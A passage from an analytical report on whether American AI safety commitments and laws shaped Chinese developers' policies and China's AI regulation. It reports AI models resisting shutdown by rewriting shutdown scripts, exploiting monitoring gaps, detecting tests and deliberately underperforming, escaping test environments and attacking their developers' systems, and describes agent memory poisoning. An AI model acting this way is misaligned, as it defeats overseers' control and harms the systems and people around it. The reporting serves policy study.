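The term "systemic risk" in the title is only weak evidence of European influence. According to IT之家, DeepSeek wrote that people usually call such dangers systemic or frontier risks and that it would use "systemic" for both. The term has also spread to American texts. METR (2025) published a sample safety policy, based mainly on the Code, for companies to adapt. Its summary refers to "systemic risks", and a drafter at DeepSeek could have picked up the term there.

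The definitions are much stronger evidence. The Code defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". DeepSeek's definition, as reported by 赵, lists the same three verbs in Chinese, in the same order. The Code then names eight possible sources of this risk: misalignment with human intentions, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to new goals, the pursuit of power, and creating or improving AI systems autonomously. The definition 赵 reports includes the last seven in the same order.

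Two groups of drafters working independently would have been unlikely to choose the same seven items, especially since few people use the term "self-reasoning" for a danger from AI. Even if they had chosen the same seven, they would rarely have listed them in the same order, because seven items can be ordered in 5,040 ways.

Other definitions also suggest that DeepSeek drew on the Code. For weapons, both texts list design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use in the same order, though that order is natural enough that it would prove little alone. For manipulation, both single out large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code also requires the "safety margin" that DeepSeek requires for L3. It asks companies to publish a summarised version of their framework where this helps to reduce risk, and DeepSeek called its document a summary.

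DeepSeek copied selectively, leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons, as the current American policies do. It also wrote that its policy concerned "high-impact dual-use capabilities". The AI Act uses the term "high-impact capabilities", and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used "dual-use" for powerful AI models. The phrase may combine the two, but "dual-use" is so common in discussions of dangerous technology that it is weak evidence of the source.

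### Evidence from citations and dates

DeepSeek cites version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework for its red-line analysis, according to 观察者网, which worked from a saved copy. The citation doesn't show where the rest of DeepSeek's policy came from.

The European wording could have reached DeepSeek in two ways. Its lawyers may have taken it from the Code to meet the company's duties under the AI Act. Or it may have come through Concordia AI, which knew both DeepSeek and the European rules. The European AI Office had picked Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. If the wording came from the lawyers, the policy would be mainly a response to foreign law, while if it came through Concordia AI, DeepSeek would have learned at least partly from a Chinese intermediary. Both could have happened, since the committee includes legal and policy staff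 and DeepSeek was already paying Concordia AI for an evaluation.

The American slowdowns are very unlikely to have inspired DeepSeek's policy. 程 links the policy to announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic on 1 December that they would slow down, but DeepSeek published it just two days later. A company could hardly write a 12-page policy, choose its reference models and set up a committee in that time. Concordia AI had also published its evaluation on 25 November, having tested the model with and without safeguards in areas that match the policy's, so DeepSeek must have begun preparing before the American announcements. The announcements could have persuaded DeepSeek to publish sooner, while the subject was in the news.

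OpenAI's document of 18 November is only slightly more plausible as a source. It came out 15 days before DeepSeek's policy, which left enough time to borrow a clause but not to plan and complete an outside evaluation. The earlier American policies had been public for years, so the dates don't rule them out.

### What each source explains

The ethics committee is the most clearly Chinese part of the policy. China's trial measures on ethics review in science and technology took effect in December 2023. They require many organisations that do sensitive research, including on AI, to set up a science and technology ethics committee with at least seven members, a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee has nearly the same name, the same minimum size, one chair and two vice-chairs. The measures call for members from outside the organisation, whereas DeepSeek seems to invite outsiders only when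 it needs them. DeepSeek appears to have taken a body that Chinese rules already encouraged and given it the new job of deciding whether the public may download a model.

| Possible source | What it explains well | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The risk areas, their definitions and the safety margin | The committee and the separate tiers for open weights |
| Shanghai framework 2.0 | The red lines and how to analyse them | The tiers based on other companies' models |
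| Chinese ethics rules | The committee's name, size and leadership | The tests and thresholds |
| American company policies | The general idea of tying tests to release decisions | The European definitions |
| Chinese leaders' statements | The effort to combine openness with control | Any technical detail |
| DeepSeek's own needs | Separate approval for weights and tests without filters | The close match with foreign wording |

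DeepSeek's tiers are the hardest part to trace. OpenAI made a similar pair of comparisons for gpt-oss in 2025, measuring versions trained for misuse against both open-weight models and its own closed model, o3. It found that these versions were less capable than o3 and added little to what open-weight models could already do, which contributed to its decision to release the weights. DeepSeek could have turned that reasoning into a general rule. But it could easily have thought of the comparison with open-weight models itself, because the danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. The comparison with closed models is less obvious, so some American influence on the tiers is plausible but far from certain.

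The American contribution is clearer in the Code itself. Its four risk areas correspond closely to the four that OpenAI set out in 2023, and it calls for the kind of written policy that Anthropic had introduced. The experts who drafted the Code could draw on two years of American policies when they decided what a safety framework should contain, though they did not simply copy them and kept manipulation as a risk area after OpenAI had dropped it. Without those policies, the Code would probably have been vaguer, and so would DeepSeek's document.

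Voluntary American policies thus helped shape the content of DeepSeek's policy, but European law and Chinese politics better explain why DeepSeek wrote one. If Alibaba or Zhipu publishes a policy next, its wording will help separate these influences. If it uses the European definitions but not DeepSeek's tiers, that would suggest Chinese companies are responding to the AI Act or to Concordia AI's advice. If it uses the definitions and also sorts models into L1, L2 and L3, DeepSeek has probably become the example other Chinese developers follow.

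## Do Chinese developers do what their promises say?

Up to September 2026, Chinese developers published safety results for very few of their models, and nothing suggests that the December 2024 commitments quickly changed this. The clearest changes came in the second half of 2026, when DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation, Tencent brought in outside testers before a release, and MiniMax held back some of a new model's abilities. Stronger models, European law and the Chinese government's wishes explain these steps at least as well as the American example does. American companies have kept their promises unevenly, though they have published far more safety results.

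### How often developers publish test results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 models (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1%) had one at or before launch. For 813 models, it found no safety disclosure of any kind.

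The other 13 presumably came with a general safety statement but no result for that model. Of the 31 results, 22 appeared only after launch. The companies may have run those tests earlier, but outsiders saw the results too late to object to the release.

This count treats a company that tests in private the same as one that doesn't test, and it certainly leaves out some testing. In his newsletter ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding reported that CAICT published evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. CAICT had found high risks in Chinese models but left most of the results anonymous, so readers couldn't match them to products. Officials close to the industry may therefore know much more about how these models perform than customers or foreign governments.

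The count also gives every release the same weight. Suppose a company releases a flagship model and nine smaller versions of it, and publishes a safety result only for the flagship. Its rate is 10%, even though it tested the model most likely to do harm. Alibaba has released its Qwen models in many sizes and versions, which could lower the overall figure substantially.

Four of the nearly six years also came before most of the companies had promised anything. The totals still limit how high the publication rate could have been since then. If all 31 results came after December 2024, the rate since the commitments would be about 10% if 300 of the releases also came after that date, and about 6% if 500 did. On any likely split, most models still came out without a published result. But the totals are equally consistent with a steep rise after the commitments and with no rise, and only yearly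 figures could show which happened.

None of this proves that a company broke a promise. Companies that signed the Chinese commitments promised to red-team their models before release but not to publish the findings, and Moonshot never signed. But the signatories also promised to disclose their safety measures and be open about their models' risks, which is harder to reconcile with the many releases that came with no safety disclosure.

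The 3.6% would be more informative alongside an American figure for the same years. American companies also release small models with little documentation, but their leading models usually come with a system card, which California's law now requires from the largest developers. Among flagship models, the American share is almost certainly higher than the Chinese share.

### Safety and transparency scores

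For the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked outside experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices. The experts relied mainly on what the companies had made public. Anthropic came first, while xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French) received failing grades, so nationality is a poor guide to which companies failed.

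The reviewers found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers. They also credited it with building some safety research into its products and having some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents.

An earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), ranked no Chinese company in its top three, but its reviewers praised several practices that Chinese regulation requires, including content labels and incident reports. They thought these rules, together with voluntary national standards for managing risk, held Chinese companies to a higher minimum standard than Western ones on some indicators. A Chinese developer can therefore earn part of its grade by obeying Chinese law, without following an American example.

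Like the SemiAnalysis count, the grades are flawed in that a company that does careful work in secret will score badly. They also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek got a failing grade in the summer of 2026, before it published either an outside evaluation or a safety policy. Its next grade should be better, but some of the improvement will come only from publishing more about its safety work.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) measures how much developers disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. Its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* examines, for example, what DeepSeek has said about its training data. DeepSeek disclosed that some of the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have learned from them indirectly. The report notes that DeepSeek had not made clear which data it collected itself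 and which came from existing public datasets. A company could answer such questions fully without publishing anything about whether its model helps people make weapons.

Stanford's scores can't show whether the December 2024 commitments made Chinese companies more open, because Stanford first scored DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025. The scores also show that openness can decline without Chinese involvement. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though Stanford also changed its questions and the list of companies it scored.

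### The policies promised at Seoul

The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledges, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had to publish a safety policy by the Paris summit of February 2025. None of them is on METR's later list of twelve companies with safety policies. The list includes nine of the eleven American signatories, all except IBM and Inflection.

Twenty companies had signed by then, and eight of them had no policy on METR's list. If nationality made no difference, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among those eight is

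8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18 ≈ 5%.

The gap between the two countries is therefore probably not due to chance, but nationality may not be the cause. The Chinese signatories were young companies with small staffs, while most of the American signatories were large or already had safety teams. MiniMax and 01.AI also signed nine months after the others. 01.AI then switched from training very large models to building business products, so it had less need for a policy.

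Inferential Gap (2026), a newsletter, wrote in August 2026 that Zhipu had since taken two of the most significant frontier safety steps of any Chinese developer so far, both within little more than a month. Even if one of these steps counts as the promised policy, Zhipu took it more than a year late.

### The American record

American companies had more time and money to keep their promises, and still kept only some of them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used a detailed scoring guide to grade 16 companies, most of them American, on the eight promises of July 2023, based on what the companies had disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

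The companies did better on promises that were easier to keep. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, gives an average score of 71% for sharing safety research and 48% for marking AI-generated content with watermarks. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security that they did not describe, since a detailed account could help a thief. The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so this study, too, reflects what companies publish as well as what they do.

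American companies have also changed their promises. In April 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI removed a provision from its Preparedness Framework without listing the change in the document's changelog. A Chinese company that studies American practice closely could reasonably conclude that a respected developer may publish a policy, keep most of it, and quietly drop a part that becomes inconvenient.

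The American average of about half and the Chinese 3.6% measure different things. The American figure includes partial credit for conduct on eight promises, most of which don't concern publishing test results. The Chinese figure is the share of models, many of them minor, that met a single strict condition. A fair comparison would apply the American scoring guide to the companies that signed the Chinese commitments. Until someone does that, the missing Seoul policies are the best direct comparison, because companies from both countries made the same promise with the same deadline.

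### DeepSeek's outside evaluation

The strongest evidence about a Chinese developer's conduct comes from the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's main model. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the evaluation, but Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings. They agreed on the fee beforehand, and it did not depend on the outcome.

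These terms compare well with American ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes what leading developers allow outside testers to publish. Some testers may publish freely after a model's release, as long as they tested the released version. Others need the company's approval, or must let it remove confidential passages. OpenAI has the final say over which parts of an outside report appear in its system cards.

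American companies, however, usually give testers access before release. Concordia AI published its findings about three months after the August version came out, too late to affect the decision to release it. DeepSeek also gave up less by having no veto over publication, because the model was already public and anyone could test it and publish the results without asking. Concordia AI earns money by advising companies and may hope for more commissions, which is a reason for some caution, but it published enough unflattering results to suggest that it was not lenient with its client.

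The evaluators covered the four risk areas in DeepSeek's later policy, from cyberattacks to loss of control. They used standard question sets and tried to get past the model's safeguards, testing the model with and without the extra guardrails a hosted service can add. They then compared it with DeepSeek's April version, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

The August version was much safer than the April one, but not in every way. It was less able to manipulate people covertly, because its attempts were easier to spot. It was also much more reluctant to persuade people on harmful topics, but still clearly less reluctant than the other companies' models. In cybersecurity, it could help a user find and exploit weaknesses but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might make certain laboratory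 problems easier for someone without the usual knowledge.

The results on shutdown were more worrying. In the relevant tests, the model rewrote the instructions meant to shut it down 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% of the time with them. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similarly mixed results from a Chinese AI safety group, which found stronger controls than in previous versions but also found that the model could disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

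These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Concordia AI frequently saw this in its shutdown experiments. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or it might resist shutdown because it treats the scenario as fiction, so the percentages could be too low or too high. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. As this continues, outsiders will learn less from such evaluations about how either country's models behave in ordinary use.

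When the testers adapted their attacks to what had worked before, the model's safety scores were roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 lower than in ordinary use, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but they apply only to the hosted service. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that FAR.AI, an American research group, had already called the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

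Concordia AI tested the model only through DeepSeek's online interface, so its evaluation could not show what the model could do if someone retrained its weights for misuse. DeepSeek's own tests without filters had the same limitation.

The comparison between April and August is the most important evidence on conduct because it shows, more clearly than any pledge or policy could, that DeepSeek must have changed its training, its guardrails or both. The evaluation doesn't show why. DeepSeek could have been responding to criticism of the April version, to its own tests, or to the AI Act's rules for such models, which the European Commission had begun enforcing shortly before the new version appeared.

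### Models and abilities held back

Several other Chinese developers changed how they release models in the autumn of 2026:

| Developer | What it did | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test Hy4 before release; announced steps to reduce its models' cyberattack skills | Safety |
| Alibaba | Announced steps to reduce its advanced models' cyberattack skills | Risks of releasing weights |
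| Moonshot | Offered Kimi K3.1 Pro online on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November | Possibly commercial |
| MiniMax | Weakened some of M4's cyber skills, delayed its weights, and kept a stronger edition for approved institutions | Safety |

Moonshot's twelve-day delay, which Willison (2026) described, shows why a company might stage a release for reasons other than safety. A company that sells access to a model earns more while nobody else can host it, and twelve days is long enough to profit from the excitement of a launch. It also gives outside testers little time to do thorough work. Tencent's case is stronger because outside firms examined its model before release, as the Chinese commitments had called for.

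MiniMax went furthest. It launched M4 on 3 December and described the model as being at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source AI. M4 was available online immediately, and the weights were to follow some weeks later, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026), an entry in a software directory, says the company wanted to complete internal and outside safety evaluations before releasing the weights.

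MiniMax had reason to be careful with M4. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported for the state-run Global Times that during training and testing MiniMax saw the model break modern encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken, and find serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of software. M4 also combined flaws to escape its closed environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, after which the company strengthened its defences. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and offered them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions.

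CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) gives a partly different account, in which a separate model called MIM broke the ciphers. MiniMax kept that model inside the company, except for giving vetted researchers access. If CoinLab is right, MiniMax withheld an entire model, which is a greater sacrifice than weakening one. In both accounts, the company kept its models' most dangerous abilities from the public.

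How much protection this gives will depend on how MiniMax weakened M4. Training the model to refuse would give little protection once the weights were out, but if the public version never learned the skills, adding them would take much more work. The delay at least gives testers a chance to find out which method MiniMax used.

#### Did MiniMax follow Anthropic?

Anthropic had made a similar choice eight months earlier, in April 2026. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. Each company had built a model unusually good at attacking computers and restricted those skills to people it had approved.

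Similar capabilities explain most of this. A company whose model has just attacked its own computers can see the danger without a foreign example. Companies in both countries also released less capable models more widely. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as open-source in June 2026 even though it matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks. If MiniMax had simply wanted to look like Anthropic, it could have restricted a model much sooner.

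But capabilities alone do not determine what a company does about them. MiniMax could have released all of M4 or none of it. Giving vetted defenders early access is a more specific solution, and by the summer it was well known. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast on Chinese technology, discussed a "China's Glasswing" as one of three possible futures for Chinese AI governance, between unrestricted release and full nationalisation. But competent engineers could also think of it themselves, because the skill a criminal uses to break into a hospital's computers can also help the hospital find the vulnerability first.

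A third explanation is Chinese government policy. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) explains that the proposal would cover transfers of the technology itself but not foreigners' use of a model through a website or app. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed registration for open release and foreign licensing. MiniMax offered M4's restricted skills only to institutions in China, which is consistent with the government's wish to control where such technology goes. If MiniMax had been thinking only of software defence, it might have included some foreign partners.

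The American example came from the government as well as from a company. By June, the US government was debating how Anthropic should release its later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Chinese reader could have learned from this that governments will take charge of such releases if companies do not act first.

If MiniMax had an 80% chance of restricting M4 after Anthropic's decision, and would have had a 70% chance without it, Anthropic's example added ten percentage points. Both numbers are guesses. The effect could be larger on how MiniMax restricted the model, because Anthropic had shown that a company could restrict its best model and still attract customers. Records of MiniMax's internal discussions, if published, would be far better evidence than the resemblance between the two releases.

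### When did conduct change?

There is little sign that the December 2024 commitments had a strong effect of their own. Such an effect should have appeared in 2025, when the promises were new and CAICT was promoting them. The missing Seoul policies, the anonymous test results and the low rate of publication all suggest that companies carried on much as before, or at least did not disclose any changes. Some may have improved their private testing, which would not appear in any count or score.

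The case for a change in the second half of 2026 is much stronger. Within a few months, DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and MiniMax took steps that required sacrifice or could be checked, and Zhipu had begun to do so in the summer. All five had signed the Chinese commitments. Moonshot, which had not, delayed releasing its weights for no clear safety reason. This pattern is consistent with signing having mattered, but one non-signatory is too small a comparison group, and the gap of about 20 months between signing and acting makes the signatures an unlikely trigger.

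The events of 2026 fit the timing better. The models had become dangerous enough to threaten their own developers, AI agents escaped their test environments that summer, European regulators gained enforcement powers in August, and Beijing was paying closer attention to open weights. The commitments could still have made it easier for companies to respond, by giving each one a named person responsible for safety and a reason to hire testers. American influence is easiest to see in the methods, such as the tests that Concordia AI seems to have taken from American research.

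MiniMax's release of M4 will soon test whether the change lasts. If the company publishes its safety evaluation results before it releases the weights, M4 will join the few Chinese models with a safety result available by launch, of which SemiAnalysis found only nine in nearly six years. If it releases the weights on schedule without any results, outsiders will again have to take its word that it ran the tests and that the model passed.

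## Have American laws influenced Chinese regulation?

There is no public sign that California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act has influenced a Chinese rule. China had binding AI rules years before either law existed, and it wrote them mainly to control information. Chinese officials have since paid more attention to severe risks, but they seem to be responding more to the capabilities of AI models, including American models, than to American laws.

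### China regulated first

The Cyberspace Administration first regulated recommendation algorithms, which choose what each person sees in a news or shopping app. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the agency's March 2022 rules told platforms to spread "positive energy". That instruction was too vague to enforce, but the rules did lead platforms to let users turn recommendations off. Rules for deepfakes and other synthetic media followed in January 2023 and required labels and real-name registration. In July 2023, the agency and six other government bodies issued rules for generative AI.

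China issued its generative AI rules in July 2023. The United States then had only the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House that same month. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 more than two years after China issued its rules.

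China also had its own reasons for these rules. The Communist Party worried that personalised feeds would crowd out official news, and that convincing fakes would weaken its control over information.

American advances in AI can weaken Chinese regulation as well as strengthen it, and ChatGPT helped loosen China's generative AI rules. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars objected publicly, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. ChatGPT had recently shown that Chinese developers were behind, the economy was weak, and American chip export controls threatened to slow the developers further. The final version of the rules was much milder.

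### What the generative AI rules test

Companies must register a chatbot or image generator before offering it to the Chinese public, and they had registered 302 by the end of 2024. According to Concordia AI, a developer seeking registration tests its model on a bank of questions about the risks listed in a technical document that the standards committee TC260 published in February 2024. Regulators then test the model themselves before deciding whether to approve it.

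The document lists 31 risks in five categories: violations of "core socialist values" (8 risks), discrimination (9), commercial misconduct (5), infringement of other people's rights (7), and unreliable answers in specialised services such as medicine (2). The developer needs at least 2,000 questions covering the list. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

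A model could pass all this without anyone measuring whether it can carry out a cyberattack. The document mentions deception, self-replication and misuse for cyberattacks as long-term risks, but not among the 31. The rules also leave out models a company uses only for its own research, as the newsletter *China and the US take action to regulate AI* pointed out in 2023. California's law partly covers such models.

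The Chinese system is stricter in that officials can refuse to let a chatbot launch, whereas California's SB 53 lets each developer set its own risk thresholds. A Chinese regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would therefore have little reason to imitate SB 53, since adding questions on those capabilities to the existing test would be simpler and would give the regulator more control.

### Severe risks in the Governance Framework

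Severe risks have entered Chinese policy mainly through the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 writes under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. It has released a version each year, and the three differ as follows:

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
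|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might replicate itself, seek power and compete with humans for control | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Some models have already resisted shutdown and deceived testers |
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse in biology and cyberattacks | More on the abuse of open-source models | More on automated cyberattacks, including ones that an agent starts itself |
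| Risk grading | None | Introduces grading principles | Grades by field of use, level of intelligence and scale of use |
| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | A separate category and a risk management framework |

In version 1.0, the drafters could not rule out loss of control. Version 2.0 made the scenario more specific, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and a later expert commentary on the regulator's website referred to AI "breaking loose". However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, published after version 2.0, that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

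Citing industry reports, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that models have already changed or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and have deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested. It also says that models have broken out of test environments and attacked real systems to improve their scores. In its preface, the framework warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and questions whether people will still be able to predict and control its course. It calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks, which falls well short of a rule about when to withhold a model.

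The new category for agents covers four kinds of failure. An agent may have too many permissions or a stolen identity, misunderstand its goal, use a tool that someone has tampered with, or act on a corrupted memory. For example, an attacker might plant a false supplier's bank details in the memory of an agent that pays a company's bills. The agent would then send money to the attacker even though it followed its instructions correctly.

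The framework also acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and that outsiders can hardly check the safeguards on a closed one.

None of the three versions is legally binding. Concordia AI notes that version 1.0 was not even a formal standard, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls it a "toolbox" that prepared for more detailed rules. But companies can't simply ignore the framework. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may follow version 3.0 when they supervise companies. A longer text of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), adds that the framework sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models.

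### No trace of the American laws

Only version 3.0 could have drawn on the American laws as enacted, since TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. The laws can't explain the timing of version 3.0, because TC260 has published every version during China's cybersecurity week in September. TC260 would very probably have produced a third version even if California and New York had not passed the laws.

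The framework's content does not suggest copying from the American laws. Those laws cover developers based on their training compute and revenue, whereas the framework grades risks by how and where people use AI. Its preface, principles and account of model risks cite no American law or standard. The clearest allusion to the United States is a complaint about "individual countries" that use export controls to cut others off from chips and software.

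The framework doesn't cite SB 53 or the RAISE Act. That alone would prove little, but its principles also contain no equivalent of the laws' distinctive details, such as their compute and revenue thresholds and their deadlines for incident reports.

China's planned AI law doesn't yet provide evidence either way. The national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In August 2026, a senior Chinese diplomat told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research on such a law.

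Scholars have also written their own drafts. The best known, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated AI regulator, special duties for foundation models and licences for high-risk activities. SB 53 contains no licensing system, and the first version of the Chinese draft dates from 2023, before California's legislature considered the bill. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that a group at Nanjing University has proposed a short law of general principles that would leave the details to later rules. If the official draft required large developers to publish safety policies and report incidents within 15 days, American influence would be much more likely.

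*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* proposes that China adopt binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53, which it treats as something China had not yet done. It argues that such rules would make China's appeals for international cooperation more credible, and that a low-cost measure against catastrophe would serve the interests of China's rulers.

#### A possible debt to NIST

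The American policy most likely to have influenced official Chinese thinking is a voluntary standard, the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published it in January 2023. Its four functions are govern, map (identify risks in their context), measure, and manage (act on those risks).

In December 2024 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, recommended a framework to Chinese companies in *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024). The framework's four parts, systematic governance, risk identification, risk assessment and risk response, correspond in order to NIST's functions. CAICT also wrote that it had drawn widely on international action and the efforts of other economies.

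The match is suggestive, but identifying, assessing and responding to risks is the normal order of work in any field, and the international standard ISO 31000 follows it too. Only the choice to make governance a separate part alongside those steps points to NIST in particular. Some influence is plausible, but CAICT's report was advice to industry, so proof of that influence would show only that one voluntary document had drawn on another.

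### Reactions to American models

American influence is much easier to see in the incidents that version 3.0 describes. The document names no companies, but the behaviour closely resembles published American cases. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI models interfered with their own shutdown scripts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chinese drafters also had a domestic case to consider, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British testing environment in August.

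Chinese policymakers could learn from these incidents without adopting any American rule. American laws could therefore influence Chinese policy by leading companies to publish more about what goes wrong.

A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly said that the subject had risen on Beijing's agenda mainly because the technology had developed, and partly because groups within China had raised the issue and got leaders' attention.

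China can respond to the capabilities of a US model without imitating a US rule, as its reaction to Anthropic's Mythos shows. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in an article that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security across the board. Much of this warning depended on Mythos, and Chen could have written the same article without SB 53.

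To imitate American practice, China would ask its developers to do what American companies do, such as withhold a model that is too good at hacking. A minister who sees Mythos as a foreign threat might instead want China to have an equally capable model for its own defence. Fear of an American model could therefore speed up Chinese development as easily as restrain it.

### The July 2026 benchmark

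Three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began building a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post, reported that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help. The article listed Mythos as a keyword and discussed the project in the context of stronger oversight in the United States and Europe.

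The official reasons in the article don't include Mythos. The centre said that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform to support compliance. The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will combine human judgement with stress tests and fuzzing (feeding a system many unusual inputs to see what makes it fail).

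A benchmark designed in response to Mythos would surely measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, but none of the six dimensions does. The plan includes resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Such resistance would make misuse harder, but testing it would not show how much harm a model could do once someone got past the safeguards.

The centre probably took the benchmark's list of risks from a Chinese source, TC260's document of February 2024. Both cover 31 risks in five categories, and two groups are very unlikely to arrive at both figures separately. TC260 wrote the document more than two years before Mythos appeared, mostly to control content. Mythos may have made officials more willing to pay for safety testing, but there is no evidence that it shaped this project.

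### From voluntary practice to duty

The Chinese government can turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty, as it did with labelling. The industry first made a pledge on deepfakes, and binding rules followed in January 2023. More detailed measures, in effect since September 2025, require companies to mark AI-generated content with a visible label and another in the file's metadata.

The same could happen with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a few developers started testing whether their models can attack a computer network, TC260 could write the method into a standard, and the Cyberspace Administration could add it to the test that every public chatbot must pass. TC260 took a step in this direction in January 2025, when its draft list of future standards included some on loss of control and cyberattacks.

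Chinese regulators may turn to AI agents next. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and China's economic planning agency issued joint guidelines on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first of their kind in China. Under the guidelines, according to The Straits Times, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. The government has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated, but Chinese standards do allow developers to commission outside assessments, a less intrusive version of the practice.

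Officials can also stop a practice without passing a law. Singer and Sheehan wrote in July 2025 that Chinese developers had been fairly free to set their own frontier safety policies, but might now hesitate to depart from unwritten Party norms. Provincial authorities were reportedly screening DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its staff had handed in their passports because they knew things the government might treat as state secrets. A company in that position would probably ask permission before giving a foreign evaluator early access to a model, and officials could refuse.

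### Has China influenced rules abroad?

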